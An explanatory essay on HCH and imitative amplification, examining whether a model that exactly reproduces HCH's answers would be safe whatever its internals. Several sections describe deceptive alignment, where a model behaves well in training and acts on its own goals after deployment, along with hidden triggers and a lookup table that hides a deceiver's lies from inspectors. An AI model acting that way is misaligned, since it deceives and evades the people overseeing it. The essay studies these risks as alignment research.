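# Would a model that answers exactly as HCH does be safe regardless of its internals?

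## What is HCH, and what would an exact copy of it be?

HCH is an imagined system for answering questions, in which a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered it as the best way then known to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question, meaning roughly what the person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has.

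Nobody can build HCH, because it would require an endless supply of copies of one person. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems that try to do what people want, because a training method called iterated amplification is meant to produce a machine-learning model that gives the answers HCH would give. One argument is that a model which did this perfectly would be as safe as HCH itself, whatever its internals (the weights, the computations and any goals inside the model). For that argument to work, "perfectly" has to mean much more than giving the same answers as HCH on a test.

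### How iterated amplification works

The method is meant for tasks where a training signal is hard to get. People can teach a model to label photographs because they can check the labels, but hardly anyone can check an economic policy or a transit plan without waiting years for the results. The model could game an easier measure, such as user satisfaction. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person use the model's help to produce the training signal.

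The person, H, receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the model, M, answer those, and H uses their answers to write an answer to the original question. Training then adjusts M to produce H's answer on its own, given only the original question. The process then repeats with the improved M. H and M together form the amplified system, written Amp(M). Training one model to reproduce the answers of a slower or larger system is called distillation.

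Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses a personal assistant as its example. H, doing the assistant's job, has one copy of M schedule the client's team meeting, another handle the lunch order and another handle the client's budget. H then combines the results to make better decisions than H could alone in the same time. The next M learns to make those decisions in a single step.

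At the start M answers at random, so H ignores it and answers only easy questions. M learns those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for M to answer, M learns the slightly harder answers, and the process repeats. At every point H and M together are modestly smarter than M alone, and the answers M learns from improve as M does. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network learned to predict the moves chosen by a slow search that the network itself guided.

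Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. M learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while learning the answers directly took tens of millions of examples. The experiment shows that the loop can be stable but, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether people can split up interesting real questions. Eight years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms for overseeing AI.

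The 2018 design splits questions only to generate training data. The finished M has no tree inside it, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not work the way the tree does. It may use shortcuts that consider a whole problem at once, which they want because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient. Training therefore pushes M towards the tree's answers but doesn't specify the internal process M uses to reach them.

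### The tree

Suppose that every distillation is flawless and that H always consults ten copies of M. In the first round M is useless, so the resulting model answers as H would alone. In the second round H consults ten copies of that model, and the result answers as a team of 11 people would. The third round gives a team of 111, and each later round again multiplies the team by ten and adds one. HCH is the limit of this process, where H consulting copies of HCH gives the same answers as HCH itself.

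Christiano defines HCH by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore has a machine too, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on without end.

Readers of Christiano's post asked at once how this ever bottoms out. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, it doesn't, and the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. A commenter called Vaniver described a policy that does finish. Hugh answers whatever he can answer, and splits anything too complicated into smaller questions. Asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and send each lemma to a copy, who might need three smaller lemmas, until some copy finds one that can be proved on the spot and the proofs travel back up. The same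 hazard exists in working software. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a language model that can call itself on subproblems, and leaves its output undefined whenever a call fails to return; the experiments simply cap the number of steps. (Where the recursion never bottoms out, Christiano concedes, more than one system can satisfy the definition of HCH.)

HCH also has many versions. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, treats it as a family with two settings, the person and the time each copy gets to think. One could add the person's instructions and the number of consultations allowed. An exact copy of HCH would be a copy of one version, with every setting fixed.

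In the version above, the copies communicate only by receiving questions and returning answers. Alex Zhu calls this weak HCH in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* and contrasts it with strong HCH, where copies can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. According to Zhu, most people mean the weak version by "HCH", though Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

How big is the thing? A commenter called cousin_it suggested a finite case: ten levels of people, ten consultations each, one day of thinking per person. The top level holds one person, the next ten, the next a hundred, and the tenth a billion, and nobody in the tenth consults anyone. The total is

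$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

people at one day each, or about three million years of thought. Nine tenths of it happens in the bottom row, and no individual thinks for longer than a day.

Asked for the hardest problem such a tree could solve, Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". The guess depended on the person and on letting the copies pass around pointers, which are references to material held elsewhere. Christiano added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner, who was also less optimistic, objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day would be like for someone in the middle of the tree. Nobody answered this in the comments. Three million years of work would achieve little if the work needs a grasp of the subject that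 takes one person several months to develop. Zhu's FAQ also describes accumulating knowledge as difficult for weak HCH. Zhu hopes that the shared memory of the strong version will help, with people serving as workers in a larger thinking system, much as ants serve a colony.

Language models now work in trees of a similar shape. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate workspace for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. The prompts in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tell the main model to make every subquestion self-contained, because the copy that receives it never sees the overall problem, just as a copy of Hugh doesn't. Training helps with this kind of delegation. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model trained to work inside such a system scored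 an average of 12.4 points higher than the base model. These systems resemble HCH, but they have no person at the nodes, and they run the tree each time someone asks a question, whereas iterated amplification uses the tree in training and then discards it.

### A predictor in place of the person

Because no one can build HCH itself, Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. For an actual prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.

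Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a patient can take two medicines together, and asks a copy how they interact. In HCH, the copy is a perfect imitation of Hugh with all his help. In HCHᴾ, Hugh gets P's prediction of that copy's answer, which may be wrong. If it is, P then predicts what Hugh would say after hearing the wrong answer, so even a flawless final prediction gives the opinion of a misinformed Hugh. An algorithm that tried to predict HCH directly would try to predict what the well-informed Hugh would say. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but accepts this because it is easier to implement.

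Iterated amplification with a real model produces something much closer to HCHᴾ than to HCH, because H's answers in training include the current M's mistakes. So a model could reproduce its training targets perfectly and still not be a copy of HCH, if an earlier model had misled the person who wrote them.

### Imitation, approval and two kinds of alignment

There is more than one way to train M on the amplified system, and the argument about perfect copies applies only to imitative amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes this method from approval-based amplification. In imitative amplification, M is scored on how closely its answer matches the one H wrote with M's help. In approval-based amplification, H rates M's answer, again with M's help, and M is trained to get high ratings.

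Suppose a model is asked whether a bridge design is sound. If it is scored on how well it imitates H, the top-scoring answer is whatever H would have written, including any doubts and mistakes. If it is scored on H's approval, the top-scoring answer is whatever H would rate most highly, which could be a better analysis than H could have produced or a worse one that reads well.

Imitative amplification therefore tends towards HCH, a tree made only of people, while approval-based amplification in general tends towards a tree in which people alternate with models, each model trying to win the approval of the part of the tree below it. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. The limit of approval-based amplification can still be HCH if H writes an answer before seeing M's and then rates M's only on how close it is. Christiano's own plans did not rely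 on imitation alone. By Zhu's account, imitation was mostly there to get each new model started, and most of the assurance of alignment was to come from reinforcement learning in which an amplified overseer questioned the model closely.

Alignment can fail at two points in this process. One is outer alignment, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines as the match between the training objective and what the programmers want. Imitative amplification trains a model to answer as HCH would, so its outer alignment depends on whether HCH is itself aligned, which some critics doubt.

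Inner alignment concerns whether the model that training produces pursues what the objective asks for. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so the agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and either would earn the same training score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may walk competently to the wrong place. The paper's framework is about internals from the start. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches among options for those that score well on some goal, and whether a system does this depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs.

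People worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals other than the training objective and behaves well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change those goals. Once it expects no further changes, it acts on its own goals.

### What "exact" has to mean

All of this leaves the red-door agent with a perfect training record, so agreement in training can't be the standard. The argument for a safe copy needs exact functional equivalence: the model gives the same answers as HCH, with the same joint probabilities, on every possible question. In symbols, for any list of questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and any answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

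$$P_M(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid q_1, \dots, q_n) = P_{\mathrm{HCH}}(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid q_1, \dots, q_n).$$

"Every possible question" includes questions that nobody will ever ask. A model that matches HCH on all its training questions but differs on any question that mentions an event from after training is not equivalent to HCH. Real training can't achieve exact equivalence. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Even the practical requirement is broad, because the training questions have to cover both the questions people care about and all the subquestions that come up in answering them.

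The definition compares probabilities because HCH has no single answer to a question. Hugh may answer differently on a good morning than at the end of a long day. If HCH would name one diagnosis 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that always names the first is not a copy, even though it matches HCH's most likely answer. Small differences also count. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that HCH would never give, and it handles a million questions a day, it will give such an answer about once a day.

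The word "joint" is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose Hugh puts one question to three copies and goes with the majority. In HCH, let each copy have a 10% chance of a slip, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two copies slip or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.$$

Suppose we replace the copies with three calls to a model that also has a 10% chance of error on this question, but all three calls reuse the same random draw, so they are either all correct or all wrong.

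| | All three right | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| One shared draw | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Hugh's error rate has more than tripled, but anyone who tests the model one call at a time will measure the same 10% error rate as for a copy in HCH and find nothing wrong.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with coins. One forecaster believes that a coin lands tails a third of the time, with each toss independent. Another believes that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with a one-third chance of two tails. Both give a probability of 1/3 for tails on any single toss, so scoring their forecasts of single tosses can't distinguish them, however many are scored. For three tails in a row, the first gives 1/27 and the second gives 1/3.

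Joint probabilities also matter when Hugh asks his copies different questions, as he usually will. He might have one copy draft a plan and another look for flaws. If the draft has a serious flaw 10% of the time, and the checker misses such a flaw 10% of the time regardless of how the draft went wrong, a flawed plan gets through 1% of the time. That rises to 10% if the checker fails exactly when the drafter does.

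Current models do err together, often to a striking degree. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same stocks and dates, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the standard formula for $n$ voters with error correlation $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

the three together were worth about 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, where independent errors would have given 64.9%. More voters don't cure this. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the same formula levels off at $1/\rho$, so that with a correlation of 0.25 a committee of any size is worth at most four independent members. And *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the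 90.5% of the best single model.

These figures should be read with care, because they measure agreement across many questions, and some of that agreement comes from questions that mislead nearly everyone. HCH would have plenty of this kind of agreement, because its members are all the same person, with the same education and blind spots. An exact copy has to reproduce those too. It may even have to reproduce shared bad luck. If the specification of HCH picks a day at random and copies Hugh as he was on that day, everyone in the tree has any headache he had that day. A model whose three calls made mistakes independently would give Hugh a more reliable majority than HCH does, so by this definition it would not be an exact copy.

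## Why is a perfect imitator said to inherit HCH's alignment?

Suppose that people have some use for HCH in mind, such as advising a government, and that they could use a model M instead. The argument that M would be safe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. HCH is aligned, so using it in this way is safe.
2. M gives the same answers as HCH, with the same joint probabilities, on every possible question.
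3. Whether a system is safe depends only on its answers and on how people use them.
4. So M is safe, and all the remaining risk lies in the chance that M doesn't really match HCH.

The inference is valid. Write $A(X)$ for the answers of a system $X$, meaning the whole joint distribution, and $u$ for the use that people make of them. By premise 3, safety is some function $f$ of these two things and nothing else. Premise 2 gives $A(M) = A(\mathrm{HCH})$, so

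$$\mathrm{Safe}(M,u) = f(A(M),u) = f(A(\mathrm{HCH}),u) = \mathrm{Safe}(\mathrm{HCH},u),$$

and premise 1 makes the last term true. M's internals never enter the derivation. It also runs backwards: if M is unsafe in a use where HCH would be safe, M's answers must differ from HCH's somewhere. That is why anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 will look for all the remaining danger in imperfect imitation.

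People usually leave premise 3 unstated, probably because it is so natural in simpler cases. A navigator using a printed table of logarithms has no reason to care whether a clerk or a machine calculated it, as long as every entry is right. For a running AI system the premise could be false, because a computer can affect the world in ways other than through its answers. The premise also assumes that M and HCH are used in the same way. Consulting M would take far less time and effort than three million years of human thought, so people would be tempted to rely on it in ways they had never considered for HCH. The argument covers such a use only if HCH would be safe in it too.

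### What Yudkowsky granted

In 2018, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's approach could work at all, but he accepted this part of the reasoning. He wrote that an exact imitation of a human, if someone could build one, would have exactly the human's alignment properties. The same isn't true of a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a human's approval.

The difference comes from what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it solves cubes, count its moves and train on the score. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. It is much harder to check that whatever produced the program was optimizing only for solving cubes, because there are endless possible hidden side effects and nobody can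 write a simple score for their absence.

Exact imitation avoids this because M's output contains only the extras that the target's output would contain. If M writes programs exactly as a trustworthy programmer would, its cube solver contains a hidden transmitter only if the programmer would have put one there. Nobody has to list the bad extras or know how to detect them.

Yudkowsky granted this for a copy of one human but disputed both premises the argument needs for HCH. Against premise 1, he argued that good people who each see a small part of a problem for one day may not make a good system. Against premise 2, he argued that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for Shusaku's. Likewise, a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator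 but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could learn to imitate a human perfectly would therefore have to be extremely powerful already. Its developers would need a dangerous system, with no assurance of its alignment, before they could begin the scheme meant to provide that assurance.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but called it implausible and said the approach relied instead on informed oversight and on techniques for the worst case. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer examines the model's reasoning, perhaps by sharing weights with it, and so can tell when an action has an undesirable hidden purpose. The worst-case techniques would find situations where a model is likely to behave badly, or prove that there are none, or explain its internals well enough to show why it won't behave badly. Christiano added that a proof that either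 was impossible would be largely convincing evidence that the whole approach was doomed.

So the inventor of HCH accepted the inference but chose not to rely on it. Both alternatives involve examining the model's internals for evidence of what it will do. This is compatible with premise 3, because even if only answers matter for safety, people may still need to study the internals to predict the answers.

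### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger gave the argument a more formal basis in 2020. Section 1 described outer alignment as the match between a training objective and what the programmers want, but "match" is vague. Hubinger's stricter version looks only at models that achieve the best possible score. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and let $L$ be a loss function, which gives each model a number that training tries to make small. The best achievable loss is

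$$\ell^* = \min_{M \in \mathcal{F}} L(M),$$

and $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{F}: \quad L(M) = \ell^* \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

Hubinger argued that imitative amplification has a strong claim to pass this test because its optimum is known to be HCH. HCH is just a tree of many humans, so one can at least reason about it part by part, and one can instruct the humans not to do reckless things such as running arbitrary computer programs by hand. Nobody knows what the top-scoring model looks like for approval-based amplification or for debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. To trust debate at its optimum, one would have to understand superhuman play in a game of persuading people.

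Hubinger uses Goodhart's law to explain why the optimum matters even though real training never reaches it. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes hard for it. A loss function that works for today's models may therefore fail for stronger ones that optimize it further. If a model with the best possible score is known to be safe, the loss function at least doesn't fail at that extreme. Hubinger was explicit that this doesn't guarantee safety before the optimum, where a model may still be deceptively aligned.

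A commenter asked why the definition includes the word "trying" to do what we want, when an optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger replied that HCH itself would make honest mistakes and should still count as aligned. That is a reasonable definition, but it leaves a gap in premise 1, because a well-meaning HCH could give a government disastrous advice, and a perfect copy would give the same advice. The numbered argument works only if HCH is both well-meaning and competent enough for the use it is put to.

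Premise 3 is also implicit in this definition. Hubinger treats the models as functions, and a function has no internals, since two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs compute the same function. The definition then depends on whether this function is "trying" to do something, which makes sense only if what a system is trying to do can be determined from its inputs and outputs.

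### Optimal on which questions?

The definition leaves open which questions the loss covers, and the choice decides whether a deceptive model can be optimal. A common way to score an imitator is by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that HCH actually produced. Suppose, more generously than in real training, that HCH's own answers were available, and let $D(q)$ be the share of the training questions taken up by question $q$. The average loss is then

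$$L_D(M) = \sum_q D(q)\,\Big[S_q + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{HCH}}(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,P_M(\cdot \mid q)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S_q$ measures how unpredictable HCH's answer to $q$ is, which M can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. If HCH names one diagnosis 70% of the time and another 30%, a model with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while one with probabilities of 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.76. To reach the lowest possible average loss, M must therefore match HCH's probabilities on every question that appears in training. (The scoring would have to cover several answers at once to make M match their joint probabilities too.) But where $D(q)$ is zero, $q$ contributes nothing to the average loss, so M can give any answer to it without penalty.

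A long exchange in 2020 was largely about this. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (Wentworth, 2020) treats evolution as a training process that selects for reproduction. Our ancestors had no birth control, so wanting it didn't reduce their reproduction, and even an organism perfectly designed for the ancestral environment could want it. Wentworth calls this an outer alignment failure because success in the training environment was a poor guide to success in the modern one. Masturbation was available all along and presumably wasted some effort, so a fully optimized organism would probably not have done it. It is an inner alignment failure, which exists because evolution optimizes imperfectly.

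The general argument takes two steps. Let the optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) be the one with the highest expected reward,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

with the expectation taken over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly. If that policy is optimal, the objective rewards bad systems as highly as good ones, and outer alignment has failed. If it isn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to find the best policy. Either way, Wentworth concludes, a good objective and full optimization yield an aligned system, whether or not it contains an inner optimizer, meaning a part that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Deceptive alignment gets the same treatment. If a deceiver earns a perfect training score, the fault lies with an objective that gives it one.

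Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that this makes almost every problem an outer one, because no training environment is identical to the real world and most of the threats people worry about involve an AI that gains abilities it never had in training. Ngo uses outer alignment to refer only to the reward function. He considers bad behavior an outer problem if that function would have rewarded it, an inner problem if an inner optimizer chose it to further its own goals, and otherwise a failure of robustness. Wentworth accepted that the choice of objective could be separated from robustness, meaning that policies which do well in training also do well in deployment. His revised claim was that the right objective, robustness and full optimization together give an aligned system, with or without inner optimizers.

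Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had been using, replied that he had always meant the expectation to cover every situation the system could face, in the limit of infinite data, and not only the training data. On that reading, a deceptive system is not optimal, because it loses reward when it acts on its own goals, so deception is always a failure of inner alignment.

Rohin Shah, a third participant, preferred a definition under which an outer aligned reward function only has to encourage good behavior on the training distribution. Inner alignment, or robustness, then means that the learned policy behaves well, or at least not catastrophically, in deployment. Shah objected that showing an objective is outer aligned in Hubinger's sense requires reasoning about every situation that could ever arise. Behavior on the training distribution is easier to check. The drawback of Shah's definition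 is that outer alignment becomes useful but not necessary, and inner alignment is what people need.

Suppose a model is trained to match HCH and does so perfectly throughout training, but once deployed, it gives answers that serve its own goals.

| | What outer alignment covers | How this model's failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's original post | The objective, and whether success in training carries over to deployment | Outer |
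| Ngo | The reward function alone | Inner |
| Hubinger | The objective, with infinite data | Inner |
| Shah | What the objective rewards on the training distribution | Inner |

All four agree about what the model does, and none would call it an exact copy of HCH. Wentworth later updated the post to say that the others counted generalization errors as inner failures more or less by definition, and that their definitions were reasonable though the names were misleading.

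The exchange supports the argument for perfect copies. Wentworth's three conditions correspond to its first two premises. The right objective means that HCH is worth copying, while robustness and full optimization together mean that M copies it. If all three hold, an inner optimizer cannot produce a bad answer. Wentworth also holds that inner optimizers add a separate danger only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm, as some genes spread by biasing which copies an organism passes on, even when this harms the organism. That claim is harder to accept when M copies HCH imperfectly. A model that fails on purpose may have the same error rate as one that fails at random on unfamiliar questions, but it is much more dangerous.

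### No room to do harm

Prediction raised the same issue about what counts as optimal. Hubinger had argued that some proposals for training AI on pure prediction tasks fail at the optimum, because ideal prediction may be malign. This worry goes back to Christiano and concerns a predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data and favors the simpler ones. Some explanations might contain intelligent beings who broadcast the right observations for a while to be believed, then broadcast a well-timed falsehood that gives them influence over our world.

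*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (Finnveden, 2021) points out that imitating people is itself prediction, because the model predicts what a person would do and then does it. If ideal prediction is malign, imitative amplification therefore has the same problem as the other proposals. Finnveden responds by applying Hubinger's own standard, on which an optimal model has the best possible loss on all the data it ever encounters. A model that answers every science question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against anyone, because any change to an answer would make it wrong. An explanation that contains schemers has to become less accurate when the schemers use their influence, so it isn't the best predictor.

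This is the clearest account of why hidden goals would be harmless in a perfect copy, at least as far as its answers go. It works better for HCH than for many prediction tasks. When a model forecasts events that people can influence, its forecast may change what happens, and several forecasts might each come true if made. What HCH would answer is a hypothetical fact that doesn't depend on what M says.

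Finnveden's standard is a little weaker than exact functional equivalence because it ignores questions that nobody ever asks. A model that would turn hostile on reading a certain sentence still passes if it never encounters that sentence. Developers can't confirm by testing that a model meets either standard. As Finnveden notes, the schemers could do well on both the training data and held-out data, and sacrifice accuracy only after deployment. This applies to imitation as much as to any other kind of prediction.

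### Recent versions of the argument

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a related case for real imitation learners, which are imperfect, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They begin from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took over and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a human. A highly advanced learner trained to be indistinguishable from a human should avoid such an obvious difference.

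Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view, including Christiano's worry about broadcasting beings. Those beings would have to choose which world to imitate, presumably from some range of worlds worth influencing. But then it is simpler to explain the data as coming directly from that range of worlds, with no beings involved, and a predictor that favors simplicity should give that explanation more weight. They add that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives too, and conclude that a demon has been feeding us our experiences.

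The argument relies on a judgment of likelihood instead of exactness, and it concerns extinction, not every kind of harm. It also applies less well to HCH than it may seem to, because the historical record covers individual humans, and nobody has any record of how a billion copies of one person behave when they work together.

Cole Wyeth went further in 2025, arguing that faithful imitation is "kind of alignment-complete" because it would solve alignment, and any other solution to alignment must implicitly solve imitation. An AI aligned with a person needs a model of that person detailed enough to capture their values, and it must also pursue those values, which is surprisingly hard to ensure. An imitator needs only the model, since it pursues the person's values simply by acting as the person would. A faithful simulation of a trustworthy researcher could also run faster as computers improved,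 and so do a superhuman amount of alignment research.

The first half of this repeats the argument for perfect copies, with a person in place of HCH. The second half seems too strong, because a good assistant can know what an employer wants without being able to reproduce every answer the employer would give, including slips of the tongue. If Yudkowsky's point about the calculator is right, exact imitation requires much more than understanding someone's values.

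Wyeth also thinks internals matter, because they can give a reason to expect that the match will last. The learned model has to keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods, so Wyeth wants it to be a simulation of the person in a strict sense, at some suitable level of abstraction. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) says that the biggest obstacle is making sure the model has to predict only the person, not the outside world as well, which would require a very carefully constructed training environment. Wyeth also concedes that nobody could carry out the full plan yet, because models trained by imitation don't generalize well enough to unfamiliar situations.

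## Would an exact imitator share HCH's motives, and would it matter if it did not?

The argument that an exact copy of HCH would be safe makes no assumptions about the copy's motives. This may look like a gap, since people's trust in an adviser is usually based partly on the adviser's motives. The people in HCH presumably want to help whoever asked the question, but a model that gives the same answers might have different motives or none.

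### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without thinking. He used it to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator might type.

If the conversation lasts an hour, a typist can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. A very large, well-funded team could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Block suggests the team give the machine a definite personality, such as that of his Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the conversations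 that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. A two-way radio also produces clever remarks that are somebody else's, but that person has to hear the question first, whereas Block's programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began.

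Block claims that at least one way of producing intelligent behavior, retrieving it from a list, involves no intelligence on the machine's part. He admits that he can't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. He doesn't require the processing to be humanlike, and accepts that Martians who reasoned by quite different methods could still be intelligent.

Block needed such a strange example because intelligence is hard to fake. Philosophers had already used perfect actors against behaviorist accounts of pain, since someone could show every sign of pain and feel none. But anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent. Motives are more like pain, since a con artist can show every sign of wanting to help while wanting something else. So a copy of HCH could lack HCH's motives either by having none, like Block's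 machine, or by having different ones, like the con artist.

### A lookup-table copy of HCH

The team can build a copy of HCH with no motives by storing HCH's answers in place of Aunt Bertha's. For every possible question, they record HCH's possible answers and the probability of each. When someone asks a question, the machine draws one of the answers at random using those probabilities. If a random factor affects the whole tree, such as the day on which the specification copies Hugh, the machine needs a separate table for each possible outcome and one draw to choose between them. It is then exactly functionally equivalent to HCH.

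The table would be absurdly large. Take only questions of exactly 100 characters, written with 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. The number of entries is

$$30^{100} = 10^{100 \log_{10} 30} \approx 5 \times 10^{147}.$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of these questions are gibberish, but an exact copy still has to answer them as HCH would. Filling in the table would take about three million years of human thought per entry if each question went to the finite tree of a billion people described in Section 1. All the reasoning and good intentions behind the answers belong to those people. When someone later asks the machine a question, it finds the entry and prints the answer, and it has no wants in any ordinary sense.

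So equal answers do not imply equal motives. Hugh's copies care about the person asking and the table doesn't, but nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. The table doesn't refute the claim that equal answers imply equal safety, though. A government that consults the table gets the advice HCH would have given, so following it goes wrong only where following HCH would have gone wrong. Someone who rejects premise 3 of the argument, that safety depends only on a system's answers and their use, needs a different example.

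### When the table is incomplete

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which searches every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each move in a table, which needs at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ entries because each of the nine squares has three possible contents. The two players make identical moves, but intuitively only the minimax player is trying to win.

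Shah shows the difference by reversing the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax player is still unbeatable, but the table player keeps making its old moves and loses to "any opponent with half a brain". For Shah, saying that a system has a goal means predicting how it will behave in new situations like this one.

However, Shah's players are not exactly equivalent by the standard of Section 1. The minimax player takes the rules as part of its input and the table player doesn't, so they differ on any input that includes new rules. Adding 19,683 entries for the reversed game would remove the difference for that game, but not for others. And if nobody gives the minimax player the new rules, it will lose in the same way as the table. The example shows how much motives can matter in situations that a table leaves out, but a table that copies HCH exactly doesn't leave any out.

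Alfred Harwood worked out when such gaps are unavoidable, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A program that calculates a function has the same length however many inputs anyone tries, whereas a table has to grow with every input it covers. Suppose a table has $N$ cells, counting inputs and outputs, and the $i$-th distinct string fills $m_i$ of them. Even with the best possible compression, the cells take up at least

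$$L_{\min} = \sum_i m_i \log_2 \frac{N}{m_i}$$

bits, and the code that searches the table comes on top of that. For a thousand inputs with a thousand different outputs, none of which is also an input, every $m_i$ is 1 and $N$ is 2,000, so the minimum is about 21,900 bits. A program of 20,000 bits that gets all thousand right can't be a plain table. It must be exploiting some pattern in the function, though it may still go wrong on inputs that nobody has tried.

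Even at one bit per answer, a table of HCH's answers to every 100-character question would need $5 \times 10^{147}$ bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only $1.6 \times 10^{13}$. A real model that was only a table would therefore cover a tiny fraction of the possible questions and would have to differ from HCH on some of the others. Harwood draws the same conclusion about any table smaller than the number of possible inputs. When a table covers every input, Harwood sees little distinction between looking an answer up and calculating it.

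Commenting on Harwood's post, one reader argued that knowing which specific algorithm a program runs is almost always more important than knowing whether it is a table. That seems right for HCH. The table would be so large that any real copy would have to work out its answers, but the copy's reasons for doing so could still be the con artist's.

### A table of a deceiver's answers

Lookup tables are also a problem for judging a system by its internals alone. Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) discusses Christiano's proposed standard of honesty. Roughly, a system meets the standard if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other account of its beliefs. A system that is deceiving its programmers fails because reading its hidden reasoning would reveal information that it withholds from its answers.

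Hubinger then replaces the deceiver with a table of everything the deceiver would have said. The table produces the same lies without any hidden reasoning, so an inspector who looks only for scheming inside the running system will find none and may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

The same simple search program could run both this table and the table of HCH's answers, and neither table has motives. One is as safe as HCH and the other is as dangerous as the deceiver only because of their entries. (The entries are internals in a sense, but an inspector who read them would be reading the answers.) Hubinger's case therefore supports premise 3, since innocent internals don't make harmful answers safe and a lack of good intentions doesn't make HCH's answers harmful.

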